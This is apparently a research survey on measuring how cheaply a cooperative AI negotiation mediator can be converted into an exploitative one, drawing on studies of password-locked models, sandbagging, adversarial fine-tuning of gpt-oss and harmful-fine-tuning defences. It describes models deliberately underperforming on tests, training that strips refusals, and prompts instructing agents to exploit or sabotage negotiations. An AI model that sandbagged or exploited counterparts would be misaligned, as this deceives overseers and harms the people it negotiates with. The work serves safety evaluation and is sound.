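# Measuring the cost of converting a cooperative negotiation model into an adversarial one

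## What conversion cost means and how it could be measured

An AI mediator is a language model that helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement, partly by predicting what each of them wants and would accept. For example, it might predict which prices a buyer and a seller would each accept, then propose one that suits both. A model working only for the seller could use the same predictions to find the highest price the buyer would accept. The conversion cost is the least data, computing power and labour needed to turn the mediator into the seller's agent, at a stated level of success. A *cooperative model* is one that its developers trained or instructed to find agreements that serve all parties. A *converted model* is the same model after someone has retrained or re-instructed it to gain at a counterpart's expense.

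Prediction of this kind already works fairly well. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a mediator that talks privately with one party before a negotiation begins. One module conducts the conversation, and another estimates the party's priorities, emotional state and readiness to cooperate. In a role-played quarrel between flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests, the second module's estimates had a typical error of 0.61, against 0.95 for professional human mediators. The experiment involved only 38 students, and estimating preferences falls short of predicting which offers a person will accept. But the module outputs its estimates as structured data with confidence scores, so a program with different aims could use them just as easily.

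This worry predates language-model mediators. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) pointed out that understanding other people helps with coercion as well as cooperation, and that a system that learns to send messages others accept as honest has learned a skill that deception also requires. Coercion there means getting something through threats or force. Exploitation is broader and includes, for example, a seller who guesses the most a buyer will pay and charges that, without threatening anyone. The argument shows that the skills overlap, but how much work it takes to turn a cooperative use into an exploitative one is an empirical question, and measuring it requires some definitions.

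### Reservation prices and the exploitation score

A reservation price is the worst price at which a buyer or seller still prefers a deal to no deal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer can get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $1.00 gap between the two reservation prices is the surplus, and the deal price determines how the two sides divide it. At $1.50, each side gains $0.50. This even split is also the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

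Write v_S for the seller's reservation price, v_B for the buyer's and p for the price they agree on. The seller gains p − v_S and the buyer gains v_B − p. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call the difference between these gains the seller's advantage. Divided by the surplus, it can serve as an exploitation score for a model that plays the seller:

X = (2p − v_B − v_S) / (v_B − v_S)

For the rice, X is 0 at $1.50, 0.90 at $1.95, and 1 at $2.00, where the seller takes the whole surplus. A score above 1 means the buyer has accepted a deal worse than no deal. For a model that plays the buyer, the sign of X flips. A model's overall score is its average over many negotiations against a *counterpart panel*, a fixed set of scripted, AI or human opponents. The panel has to stay fixed because a softer opponent would raise X even if the model hadn't changed.

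Negotiations that end without a deal count as zero because neither side gained anything, but this leaves out some of the harm to buyers. A model that insists on $1.95 and loses half its deals scores 0.45, and that score doesn't include the fifty cents each buyer who walked away would have gained from an even split. Any report of results should therefore give the share of negotiations that end in a deal alongside X.

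Many disputes have no single price. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes an experiment in which a buyer and a seller dispute a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology, and each side divides 100 points among these issues by importance. The buyer, an AI model, had 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its bad review online. The human sellers put on average about 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the review removed. The mediator had both sets of numbers and could suggest a refund in exchange for a withdrawn review. A model on the seller's side with the same numbers could withhold the refund until the buyer had conceded everything else. Because there is no midpoint price here and a good trade raises the total for both sides, the tester must state beforehand which division of points counts as fair. X then measures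 the departure from that division, so its meaning depends on how well the division was chosen.

### Ways of converting a model

The cheapest way to convert a model is to give it new instructions. Hale and Gratch built their mediator with instructions alone. After each message, a small general model rated from one to ten whether to step in, and a larger one wrote the intervention, with instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. Anyone who can edit those instructions can replace them with adversarial ones.

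Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself, through additional training on a comparatively small amount of data or practice. The data may be demonstrations, in this case transcripts of hard bargaining that the model learns to imitate. LoRA, a popular and cheap fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The added weights come to less than 1% of the model's parameters, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

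Reinforcement learning needs no transcripts. The model practises, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, here usually the money or points won in a negotiation. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at the same task. The training program compares their rewards and adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In each training step, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had their model make 16 attempts at each of 64 bargaining scenarios, for a total of 1,024 negotiations, with the model's own share of the surplus as the reward.

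Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model happens to try. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that it slowed down or failed when the starting model almost never produced a good answer. A mediator that never opens with an extreme offer might therefore be hard to convert by reward alone. A few demonstrations of such offers could get the training started, so a test that used only reinforcement learning might overstate how hard the mediator is to convert.

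### Conversion cost and the cost curve

Let b stand for a budget and M(b) for the model that results from spending it on conversion. The two quantities of interest are the gain in exploitation and the conversion cost at a threshold t:

gain = X(after) − X(before)

C(t) = the smallest b for which X(M(b)) ≥ t

C(0.5), for example, is the cost of converting a model into one that takes three quarters of the surplus on average. The cost and the gain in score both matter, because a model that scored 0.4 before conversion would reach this threshold at low cost and with little gain.

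Reservation prices vary from one negotiation to the next, and this variation can easily obscure the effect of training when a model is compared before and after. Miceli-Barone and colleagues dealt with this by running the original and trained models on the same scenarios with the same random seeds, so that both faced identical reservation prices, and then comparing the results pair by pair.

Transfer learning, the use of experience from one task to learn another faster, has long had a measure like C(t). Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list "time to threshold" among five ways to score the benefit of earlier training. They say its main fault is that someone has to choose the threshold, perhaps arbitrarily, and the apparent benefit depends on that choice. Trying a range of thresholds gives a curve instead of a single number. For conversion,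 this is the *cost curve*, which plots the exploitation score against the budget.

The measured cost for the same model could differ a hundredfold depending on whether a tester sets the threshold at half or 95% of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of that gap, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

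The formal measure closest to C(t) is the definition of task complexity by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. For a given model, they define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on the task when it has access to the model's weights. Conversion cost replaces program length with budget and task score with exploitation. They prove that no procedure can compute the true minimum length, so every measured length is an upper bound. Measured conversion costs are also upper bounds, because nobody can try every recipe. A measured cost of 40 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for 40 hours, or the equivalent) shows that 40 are enough, but not that 10 would fail.

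On their curves, well-chosen prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training on a small sample of data did best in the middle range, and trained add-ons such as LoRA did best where length hardly mattered. A curve drawn from one method would therefore overstate the conversion cost over part of its range, so the tester should use the best result from any method at each budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and leave out the effort of finding it, but conversion cost includes that effort, such as a month spent searching for a one-line prompt.

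The budget in C(t) therefore covers demonstrations, practice negotiations, GPU-hours, staff time and failed runs. Failed runs are easy to forget and can use a lot of compute. In the bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, one full training run took up to 192 GPU-hours (eight processors for up to a day), and all the fine-tuning together took about 3,000. That total includes several different experiments and discarded debugging runs, so it overstates the compute needed for a single conversion. But 192 GPU-hours is the figure for someone who already has a working recipe, and anyone who has to develop one will need more.

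These parts have no common unit, which makes "the smallest budget" ambiguous. One recipe may need 500 demonstrations and hardly any computing, while another may need no demonstrations but a week on eight processors. The tester can put a price on every part, or can cap all but one and minimise the remaining one, for example by minimising GPU-hours given at most 100 demonstrations and two weeks of an engineer's time. Either method works as long as the tester treats every model in the comparison the same way.

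### The general-model comparison

A low conversion cost does not by itself show that mediation training created a risk, because any model of that size might be just as easy to turn into a hard bargainer. The *general-model comparison* tests this by applying the same conversion to a model of equal size without cooperative training.

In a hypothetical example, if the mediator reaches the threshold in 40 GPU-hours and the general model in 120, mediation training cut the compute needed for conversion to a third. If both need 40, mediation training made no difference, and the mediator deserves no more suspicion than the general model. If the mediator needs 200, more than the general model, its cooperative training made conversion harder, which Taylor and Stone call negative transfer.

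The mediation training itself also takes compute, say 1,000 GPU-hours (again an invented number). Someone who downloads a finished mediator needs only the 40 GPU-hours to convert it, but someone who would first have to train one needs 1,040 and would do far better to convert the general model in 120. Taylor and Stone describe the same choice between counting the earlier training toward the learner's total and treating it as a "sunk cost". The sunk-cost reading is the relevant one for a mediator that its developer has already released.

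Earlier training on a related skill can make a difference of this size. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, report that first teaching a model a related form of multiplication cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after its developers' later rounds of training. The earlier version needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on school mathematics problems, while the later version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. However, those later rounds included training data for the same test, which may explain part of the drop. Multiplication in one notation is also very similar to multiplication in another, and nobody has measured whether fair mediation is that close to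 exploitation.

Mediators made by instruction alone, such as Hale and Gratch's, have the same weights as the general model, so the comparison is trivial as far as the weights go. Only the surrounding prompts and modules could make the mediator easier to convert than the general model.

The published experiments closest to a conversion test mostly start from general assistants. They can help estimate the 120 in the invented figures but not the 40, so none of them provides the comparison.

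### A changed goal, a hidden skill or a new skill

When X rises after conversion, the model may have acquired a new goal, used a skill it already had but had not shown, or learned something new. Which of these happened matters for cost because, as Donoway and colleagues observe, someone with few resources may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, while a skill it lacks is a higher and more predictable barrier.

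If a plain instruction to maximise its own profit raises the model's score almost as much as training does, the training probably changed the model's goal. In that case, the mediator could already find the buyer's limit but proposed something else. A tester who can measure prediction separately, as with the module that Bergen and Kraus built, can check this further. If X rises and the error in predicting the counterpart stays the same, the conversion redirected an existing skill.

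Sometimes a model has a skill that a plain instruction fails to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across representative inputs, and possesses it if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In their example of translation from French, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. In bargaining, a script that lists every offer to make would likewise supply the skill. Bringing out a skill the model already possesses is called *elicitation*. It is the likely explanation if ordinary instructions do little but a handful of demonstrations produces a large improvement, and if the improvement carries over to goods and opponents that the demonstrations did not include. The difference between elicitation and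 a changed goal is small, since in both cases the model already had the skill.

Teaching looks different. The score climbs slowly, over many examples or practice negotiations, and the model's predictions about its counterpart improve along with it. Donoway and colleagues offer a way to put a number on the contrast, which they call excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's error on the first training example just before it trains on that example, ℓ₂ is the error on the next, and so on through all n examples. L is the average error on new examples after training. Errors are measured in bits, so if the model gave the correct answer a probability of one quarter, the error is two bits. The difference estimates how much information useful for new examples the model took from the training data. It is near zero when the labels are random, because there is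 nothing to learn.

In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because the model learns most of what it needs from the first few examples. In teaching, it can rise at first, while the model is still learning to combine the parts of the skill. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task, finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. A fast early gain doesn't prove elicitation, though, because Donoway and colleagues warn that a model often learns the required answer format first. A bargaining model that has just learned to write its offers as valid numbers, for example, will close more deals without bargaining any better.

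A more serious obstacle for negotiation is that the mathematics of EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with a correct answer. Reinforcement learning on negotiation profits has no correct answers to encode, so the tester must rely on rougher evidence. This includes how much of the conversion an instruction alone achieves, how few demonstrations are enough to complete it, and whether the model has become better at predicting what the other side will accept.

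## Fine-tuning as a capability test: password-locked models and gpt-oss

A tester who only asks a model to perform a task can easily underestimate what it can do. The model may refuse, or the tester may have worded the request badly. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Someone who can retrain the model isn't limited by these problems, and anyone with enough hardware can retrain it once the developer publishes its weights. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore often fine-tune a model before they judge it. A low score after fine-tuning is still ambiguous, because either the model lacks the skill or the tester chose the wrong training. To distinguish between these explanations, testers need a model that is known to have the skill.

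### Skills hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built *password-locked models* in 2024 by fine-tuning a capable model on two sets of examples. In one set, every prompt contained a password and the answers were good. In the other, the prompts had no password and the answers came from a much weaker model. The resulting model solves programming problems well when the prompt contains the password, and about as badly as the weaker model when it doesn't. In the programming experiments, the capable model had 7 billion parameters and the weaker one had 1 billion.

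The score with the password shows how much there is to recover. Let S₀ be the locked model's score without the password, S₁ its score with the password, and S its score after a tester who doesn't know the password has fine-tuned it. Then

recovered share = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Suppose a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it. If fine-tuning raises its score without the password to 55%, it has recovered nine tenths of the hidden performance. If the score reaches only 20%, the training is at fault, because the model's score with the password shows that it has the skill.

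The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining a bug in a program, and multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer carries more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

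The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password, and adding more of them didn't close the gap. This is a problem for developers who use an older model's answers to test a newer one, as Anthropic had done when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills. On explaining mistakes, the locked model never reached its password score when it trained on correct reference explanations, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. It came very close to its password score on every task when the demonstrations came from the capable model used to build the lock.

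Unlocking one skill usually unlocked others. Training the locked model on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics restored about as much performance across all of mathematics as training it on a mixed set. The effect also carried over between programming and mathematics, and it appeared even when each subject had its own password, though on the exam questions it varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that giving true answers in general is a more natural pattern for the model than giving true answers only in biology, so training on one subject reinforces the general pattern. However, demonstrations from a field that the lock had not covered were not very effective.

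They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, checking only whether each answer was right. In one version the model answered 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 answers in all. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that was so bad at it that there were few correct answers to reinforce. Combining rewards with mediocre demonstrations often reached a high score in fewer steps than using rewards alone.

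A lock added by fine-tuning might be easier to remove than a limitation that formed earlier, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models (18 million parameters) with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the number of demonstrations was still small. The capable models had been specially trained in the task before they were locked, so the hidden skill may have been easier to bring out than it would be in a real case. The experiments also cover only skills that a model already has, so they don't estimate what a longer training run could teach it.

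### Later work on deliberate underperformance

Researchers have since used password locks to study *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. They also induce sandbagging more simply, by giving a model an incentive and an instruction to do badly. Fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations has continued to work well as a remedy, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

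Some methods now need even less. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) worked with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without changing any weights, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates sandbagged from honest answers, then set the activity along that direction to its level in honest answers. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction, and the method recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden gap, about as much as fine-tuning.

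Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the adjustment passed a threshold, then jumped. The direction depended on how the sandbagging was produced, not on which subject the model was withholding. A direction found with school science questions also released hazardous knowledge, which fits the earlier finding that unlocking one skill unlocks others. But prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging with a different direction, so a method that works on one kind of lock may not work on another.

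*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training a model to comply with harmful requests did not bring out its hidden skills, although earlier work had suggested that it might. Demonstrations from a different model could also disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through a problem. A model might also perform well during training so that training leaves its goals unchanged, and then go back to underperforming. Whether models can keep up sandbagging in this way is an open question. Because they might, a good score during the training run is weaker evidence than a good score on fresh problems afterwards.

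### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tried to turn the model to harmful use themselves, because a developer can't recall published weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but not enough money to train a comparable model from scratch. They tested whether this adversary could bring gpt-oss to the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

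The training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. One part rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero while scores on general science questions held up. Further training rewarded one version of the model for succeeding at biology tasks with a web browser, and a separate version for succeeding at hacking exercises. Four biology tests compared the biology version with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its High capability level.

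| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | below | one point above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below | below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below | below |

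The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused all of them. Comparing its scores before and after training would overstate how much biology it learned, since much of the change was that it stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues separated the two effects by also scoring a version trained only to stop refusing. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to the browser.

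Training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. After training on 264 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a vulnerable program to find a hidden string, the model scored slightly higher on a separate professional-level set, but the gain was within the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Training couldn't help by removing refusals, because the original model had never refused these exercises. The trained model didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Other methods, including training on successful solutions, added at most four percentage points. By a rough extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

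Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models from other developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but often only narrowly. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Only gpt-oss had gone through the adversarial training, so the comparison understates what an adversary could do with the other models, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore overstates the added danger from gpt-oss, which is an acceptable error for a developer trying to show that the danger is small.

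OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field. The company also judged that the release was unlikely to advance the biological capabilities of open models significantly, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release. They also warn that comparing each release with existing open models has limits, because a series of releases could each add little and still, together, carry open models past the threshold.

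Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of the reviewers, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, set in advance, for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but can't check how close the model came to the thresholds.

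The negative result also depends on the training recipe, so OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues name small training sets and simple tools as likely weak points. The study also considered only the adversary in its threat model. That would exclude METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then releases the new weights.

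OpenAI's framework tracked three categories of risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The adversarial training covered the first two. The study did not test persuasion or negotiation, so it is unknown how well gpt-oss would have negotiated after a comparable effort.

### Measuring the cost at many budgets

The gpt-oss study shows what fine-tuning could achieve with one large budget, but a cost curve requires the same measurement at many budgets. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for harmful fine-tuning to test whether defences against it last. These defences train a model before release so that later harmful training fails, takes longer or damages the model.

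The oldest of the fifteen defences they survey comes from *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues that aimed to make harmful uses harder. The developer simulates an adversary's training steps and adjusts the model so that those steps make as little progress as possible. Some later defences aim instead to make the model lose its general ability as the harmful training proceeds. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. If they are right, the value of a defence is the amount of work it adds for the adversary.

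Zloczower and colleagues took four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and made six defended versions of each, one per defence, plus an undefended version for reference. They trained every version on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps), once at each of three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights. They also trained four other undefended models this way, for a total of 96 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

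They saved 21 copies of the model in each run, at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and so on up to 2,292 and 3,375. Each gap is roughly one and a half times the one before, so the curve has enough detail at small budgets to show an early rise. Each copy responded to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and an automatic judge rated from 0 to 1 how useful the answers would be to the person asking. Each copy also answered 600 general questions, because a model that has lost its general ability is of little use to an adversary. Plotting both scores against the amount of training gives the cost curve.

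In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most of these runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the undefended model. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528.

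Some of these defences could have looked successful if testing had stopped after a short training run. Zloczower and colleagues point to a check used in research on attacks against image classifiers and other systems: double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack doesn't become more successful. Anyone who downloads a model can choose how long to train it, so a defence that holds for 100 steps offers little protection if they can run another 1,000.

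Measuring only at the end of a long run can also mislead. At the highest learning rate, the Qwen3 model with a defence called VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241. A tester who saw only the final score would conclude that this training never brought the model to 0.3, although an earlier copy had passed it. Conversion cost is the smallest budget that reaches the threshold, so it should be based on the earlier copy. General ability also matters. It fell from 0.455 to 0.255 in that run, so the adversary might have had little use for the result. With a defence called Vaccine on Llama 2, by contrast, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

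One defence, VAA, did hold, keeping the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. But the defended model was less capable from the start, at 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended version. The test also stopped after three passes, so it doesn't show whether VAA would hold against more.

The early part of each curve overstates the training needed, because all 21 copies come from a single long run whose learning rate starts near zero and takes 337 steps to reach its peak. Someone who planned to stop after 100 steps would raise the rate much sooner and probably get further. Measuring conversion cost accurately requires separate runs, each with a learning-rate schedule set for its own length.

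The horizontal axis also combines the amount of data with the amount of computation. By step 104 the model has trained on 832 different examples, and by step 1,125 on all 9,000. After that it repeats examples, so additional steps use more computation but no new data. To find out how many demonstrations a conversion needs, a tester has to vary that number separately from the number of steps.

### Applying the method to negotiation

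Good demonstrations of exploitation may be hard to find. A transcript shows the price that a seller obtained but usually not the most that the buyer would have paid, so skilled exploitation is hard to tell from luck. The experiments with Llama 7B suggest that a model converted using mediocre transcripts would outperform them but still fall short of its full ability, however many it trained on. If only mediocre transcripts were available, a failed conversion by demonstration would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe.

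The reward, however, is easy to compute. In a simulated negotiation the tester sets both reservation prices, so a few lines of code can calculate every deal's exploitation score without a judge or expert. The reward is also graded, so a deal that pays the seller $1.55 for the rice instead of $1.50 gets a slightly higher reward. Greenblatt and colleagues found that graded rewards sped up training somewhat but made little difference to the final result. A mediator whose proposals vary around the fair price will sometimes favour the seller by chance, which gives reinforcement learning some higher-reward proposals to reinforce. A mediator that always proposes the exact midpoint would need a few demonstrations first, though mediocre ones may be enough.

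A password lock could show whether the conversion recipe works. The tester would train a model to bargain hard when the prompt contains a password and to propose fair deals otherwise, then apply the recipe without the password. Suppose the locked model has an exploitation score of 0.6 with the password and 0 without it. If the recipe raises its score without the password to 0.55 but raises a real mediator's score only to 0.1, the mediator probably lacks the skill. However, mediation training might restrain a model more deeply than a lock does, and the small models locked from the start were several times harder to unlock.

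Refusals can also distort scores in bargaining, where a mediator may score near zero because it declines to press the buyer, even if it could predict the buyer's limit accurately. Wallace and colleagues handled refusals by scoring gpt-oss at three stages: as released, after training only to comply, and after training in the field being tested. For a mediator, the middle stage would be a version that follows instructions to favour one side but has had no practice in bargaining. Its score would help separate the effect of a changed goal from that of a new skill.

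An uneven comparison like the one in the gpt-oss study would be a more serious problem here. OpenAI could accept it because the error biased the result against the conclusion the company wanted to draw. If a tester spent months converting a mediator but only gave the general model a new prompt, mediation training would look dangerous even if it had no effect on the result.

Defences that remove knowledge look less promising for mediators than for biology. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the training data can give durable protection when it removes an entire scientific field, though results vary with the method. Halving some of the biology data in gpt-oss had no clear effect on biology scores. Filtering has worked poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxicity, and it is unclear whether filtering can help where harmful and beneficial skills overlap closely, as they do in bargaining.

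## Conversion without training: new instructions or a new objective

A mediator's goal may come from its prompt or from ordinary program code that chooses among the model's proposals. Changing either takes no training, so a test that counts only GPU-hours would miss the easiest conversions.

Researchers have measured the effect of new instructions in a six-party negotiation game. The evidence on changing a goal in code is less direct. The published designs of Cicero, Meta's player of the board game Diplomacy, and the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's mediator, show which part of each system an adversary would have to change, but nobody has published the results of such a change.

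### New instructions in a six-party game

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise that teachers use to train human negotiators. A company wants to build a sports complex on the coast and negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, an environmental group, a labour union, the neighbouring cities and the local governor. The six parties have to settle five issues, such as the size of the grant and the compensation for the neighbouring cities. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

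Every party has a private score for each option. In one version, the company gets 35 points for a grant of £2 billion, 20 for £1 billion and none without one. No deal is worth more than 100 points to any party, and each party has a minimum score that serves as its reservation price. A separate copy of a language model speaks for each party. After 24 turns of discussion, the company makes a final proposal, which passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. About 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this condition.

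The parties can't see each other's scores, but their names and the project description give strong hints. Before any discussion, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' preferences, and GPT-3.5 guessed 42%.

By default, each agent is instructed to cooperate by aiming for a balanced deal and preferring any deal above its minimum to no deal. A greedy agent still seeks an agreement but tries to get as many points as it can. An adversarial agent tries to sabotage the negotiation and scores more than 100 if it succeeds. If a deal looks likely anyway, it maximises its own score. Its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing for deals that this party will oppose but others might support. The prompt names this party in the targeted version and leaves the choice to the agent in the untargeted version.

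Converting a cooperative agent into a greedy one therefore takes a few sentences of new instructions. The prompts don't specify which deals to propose, so the conversion works only if the model can already turn a goal into offers. GPT-4 could do this. When instructed to be greedy, it proposed deals that gave it a higher score but that others might still accept. When instructed to be adversarial, it proposed deals that were good for itself and bad for the group. GPT-3.5's proposals didn't fit the same adversarial instructions.

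### Where adversarial instructions made little difference

Two teams have repeated these experiments with newer models. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, ran ten games for each set of instructions. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran 20, as the original study had. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal in the two studies that ran 20 games for each set.

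| Instructions | GPT-4 (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini (Carrasco Pollo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B (Carrasco Pollo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Greedy environmental group | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy company | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two greedy parties that share the company's interests | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Adversary chooses its victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
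| Adversary has an assigned victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

Every hostile instruction lowered the agreement rate with GPT-4, but most of them raised it with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's increase from 55% to 80% with a greedy environmental group is only five games in 20, which could easily be chance. Its increase to 90% with an untargeted adversary is harder to dismiss as chance. Qwen2.5-72B reached agreement exactly as often with an adversary as without one.

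García and colleagues found a similar pattern. Greedy instructions cut the agreement rate from 70% to zero for GPT-4o mini and from 100% to 30% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With adversarial instructions, GPT-4o mini reached agreement in 70 to 90% of games and the Qwen model in 90 to 100%.

The rules of the game probably explain much of this. The agents never vote. The program compares the company's final proposal with each party's minimum score, so the other five can affect the outcome only by persuading the company. To see how much the discussion mattered, García and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play the company alone and propose a deal from the written rules. Its proposals passed in 90% of games, compared with 80% after a full discussion. With a different prompt, discussion raised the agreement rate from 30% to 70%. But if the company can work out an acceptable deal by itself, a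 saboteur can do little harm through the discussion.

The agreement rate is also a poor measure of exploitation. All ten of García and colleagues' greedy games with GPT-4o mini ended without a deal, so their exploitation score would be zero. The parties' points are more informative. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report that a greedy environmental group finished about 13 points above the group average with GPT-4o mini and about 25 points above it with Qwen2.5-72B. The same party demanded less when its instructions were cooperative. The labour union scored fewer points in the adversarial games that targeted it than in the untargeted ones. The instructions therefore shifted points between parties, even where the agreement rate did not change.

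These gaps still don't measure exploitation, because they compare a party with the group average rather than with a stated fair deal. A party can finish above the average just because its preferences are easy to satisfy. In one of the original transcripts, the greedy environmental group offers to support the others on issues it doesn't care about in exchange for their accepting the strictest environmental option, a trade that may be good for everyone.

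The wording of a prompt can matter more than the goal it sets. Besides the goal, these prompts list steps for the agent to reason through, such as working out what the others prefer or drafting several candidate deals. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four such steps with cooperative instructions. GPT-4o mini's agreement rate ranged from 5% to 65%, a wider spread than any change of goal produced in that model, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. The combination the original study chose for GPT-4 was not the best for either model. A tester who sees no effect from one greedy prompt has therefore learned little about what greedy prompts can do, and an adversary would try more than one.

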